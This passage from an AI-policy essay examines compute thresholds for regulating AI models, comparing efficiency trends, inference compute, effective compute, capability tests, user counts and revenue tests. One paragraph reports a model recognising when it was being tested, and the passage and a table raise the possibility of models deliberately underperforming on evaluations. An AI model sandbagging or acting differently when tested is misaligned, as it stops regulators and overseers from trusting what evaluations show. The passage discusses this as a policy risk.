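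Part of the spread therefore comes from measuring different things. The broader measure is more relevant to a legal threshold because a regulator cares what a model can do, whether or not its abilities came from another model's outputs. That suggests a rate above threefold, though how far above is unknown.

The savings may also not reach small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress. It estimates by extrapolation that most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 came from switching from an older design to transformers and from balancing model size and data better. Both changes help mainly at large scale. If this is right, a rate measured on the largest models overstates the savings for small ones, and efficiency gains would slow if the largest training runs stopped growing.

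#### Which way should the number move?

To keep covering the same abilities, a law would have to lower its threshold at the rate in the table. If the threshold fell threefold a year, by October 2026 it would have been low enough to cover runs that cost $6 million. If it fell sixfold a year, it would have covered runs that a university department could pay for. Heim and Koessler call this a dilemma, because a threshold that follows capability downwards covers smaller and smaller organisations.

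They add that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society adapts to each level of ability. Software companies fix the flaws that older models can find, and defenders can use the same models as attackers. A start-up that in 2026 trains a model worse than those anybody can download adds little risk. Requiring it to file reports would make sense only if its model had an ability that stays dangerous however many people have it, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

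A law meant for the most advanced models would instead have to raise its threshold as the largest runs grow. If the 10^26 threshold were the same multiple of Grok 4's training compute as it once was of GPT-4's, it would be about 2.4 × 10^27 today, more than 600 times the figure that a threefold annual fall implies. A better estimate of efficiency can't settle this difference, because the two figures serve different aims.

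*The Closing Window* (2026) considers a later stage, when dangerous models need so little compute that developers can train them on small clusters that nobody monitors. It argues that governing AI through compute would probably stop working once a consumer graphics card is enough. A single H100 running at 40% of its FP16 peak speed performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year. If the compute needed for the same result falls threefold each year, then by about the end of 2031 one such chip could do in a year what took 10^26 operations in 2023, ignoring limits on memory. If it falls sixfold each year, the date is late 2028. Both dates assume that progress continues at the same pace, which is a lot to assume.

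### Compute spent on each answer

Training counts also leave out inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer each request, although using more of it can improve the answers. Hooker adds that some improvements need little or no extra training. A model can search a database while it answers, or process whole books along with the question, so a user could supply specialised biological data that was not in its training data.

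Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that for mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. For example, a 1,000-token answer from a model with 37 billion active parameters takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. Using 100,000 times as much compute would take about 7 × 10^18 operations, or about 21 hours on one H800 running at 10% of its FP16 peak. At $2 an hour, that would cost around $40.

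That is too much for an ordinary chat message but very little for someone looking for a software flaw. The method probably works best when the user can easily check the answer, as with a program that either breaks into a system or doesn't.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger ones. They suggested allowing for such improvements by setting the threshold with a margin of about tenfold. Reasoning models have since weakened that view, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists extra compute during use as a source of further progress. If the higher estimates by Pistillo and Villalobos are right, even for only a narrow set of tasks, a tenfold margin would not be enough.

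Because inference compute depends on the user, adding it to the legal count is less workable than using the training count to decide which models a company has to test, and then testing those models with a lot of compute per request. This doesn't help with small models below the threshold, which nobody has to test.

### Other ways to choose who is covered

Every alternative to counting operations is better in some way and worse in another.

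| What the law measures | When a developer knows the result | Cost of measuring | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Low | Move work to stages or methods that don't count |
| Effective compute | After training | High | Do badly on the chosen benchmark |
| Capability tests | During or after training | High | Choose easy tests or underperform |
| Number of users | After release | Low, except for downloaded models | Divide users among products or resellers |
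| Developer's revenue or spending | Before training | Low if auditors check the accounts | Put the work in a separate company |

**Effective compute** is the compute a developer would have needed to match a model's performance without the improvements in methods made since some reference date. Using it would in principle keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but the law would then depend on the uncertain rate of progress. Suppose the line is 10^26 operations at October 2023 efficiency, and a company trains a model in October 2026 with 5 × 10^24. If efficiency has doubled each year, the effective total is 4 × 10^25 and the model is below the line. If it has tripled each year, the total is 1.35 × 10^26 and the model is above it.

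A regulator would also have to choose a benchmark and decide how much help the model gets with its answers. Heim and Koessler think effective compute could one day serve as a kind of "GDP per capita" for AI, based on an agreed basket of tests. For now, they recommend using it only within companies, for example to decide when a model needs another round of safety checks.

Capability tests come much closer than compute counts to measuring what lawmakers worry about. Their main drawback is that a law that depends on them can't apply to a model before it exists. They are also expensive, and while a good result proves that a model has an ability, a bad one may only mean that the testers asked the wrong way, because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Companies can also choose which tests to run.

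A newer problem is that models can recognise tests. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether it was safe. This mainly affects tests of whether a model behaves well, but a model that deliberately did badly when it noticed a test would also undermine a capability threshold. The account doesn't say that Astra did this. The American order of June 2026 relies on a classified test of hacking ability, so the US has already accepted these weaknesses in exchange for a more direct measure.

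**User numbers** show how many people a failure would affect. Heim and Koessler suggest combining them with training compute to find the most widely used models. User numbers are of little use for judging the risk from weapons or hacking, where one user is enough to cause harm. A company also doesn't know them until after release, and once someone publishes a model's weights, nobody can count the people who run it on their own machines.

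Rules aimed at developers, such as California's revenue test, don't measure the model, so a company can't escape them by training more efficiently. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, uses a financial test for its strictest part. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, the full licensing scheme applies only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending. Such rules can miss a small company with a dangerous model, which becomes more likely as the compute needed to train one falls.

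Combining measures works better than choosing one. Regulators can use a financial test to identify companies able to meet heavy duties, and a compute count to spot a small company attempting a very large run. Neither measure would identify a small company that develops a model with a dangerous ability using little compute. In that case, the AI Act's power to designate individual models is more useful than any numerical threshold, provided the Commission learns about the model.

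### The number and what follows from crossing it

Several of these disputes are about what a law should require once a model crosses the threshold. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's "actual risks". Heim and Koessler would use the count only to choose which models to test. On that view, Newsom's question is an objection only to a law that requires costly safeguards based on the count alone.

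A count above 10^25 operations can have very different effects under US and EU rules. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese technology, in force since January 2025. It requires investors to notify the Treasury of certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations and prohibits certain deals above 10^25, or above 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An investor may lose a deal if the model exceeds the Treasury's limit, whereas a provider whose model exceeds the EU's threshold can contest the resulting presumption, so an error in the count matters much more to the investor.

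Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. The Treasury's rule does this by requiring notification at the lower threshold and prohibiting transactions at the higher one. The EU and California together do the opposite, since the EU requires testing, risk reduction and security measures at 10^25, while California mainly requires disclosure at 10^26. EU providers' right to object only partly makes up for this.

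Hardly any company will redesign a model to stay under a threshold if crossing it only means sending a few reports. More will if it means needing a licence or an outside evaluator, and then the gaps in how compute is counted start to matter. Hooker's and Wachter's warnings about gaming are therefore weak objections to Biden's reporting duty but much stronger objections to a licensing law with the same threshold.

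Even if everyone agreed on the consequences, other disputes would remain, including how fast efficiency improves, whether post-training belongs in the count and whether biology needs its own threshold. Evidence could narrow all of these disputes, and the companies that train the models hold most of the useful evidence.

Lawyers and engineers have one real conflict, between giving companies advance notice of the rule and keeping its number up to date. A company wants to know the rule before it spends $100 million, but a number that nobody updates soon covers the wrong models. Letting a regulator change the number also draws objections. Mowshowitz reports that one early critic of the FRONTIER Act called it an awful bill because the regulator could move its thresholds.

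A schedule written into the law, like the formula that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023, would change the threshold over time while giving companies advance notice. But lawmakers who tie a sum of money to inflation can use an official index, and none exists for training efficiency. If lawmakers had decided in October 2023 to divide the threshold by three each year, and efficiency had actually improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be eight times too high three years later.
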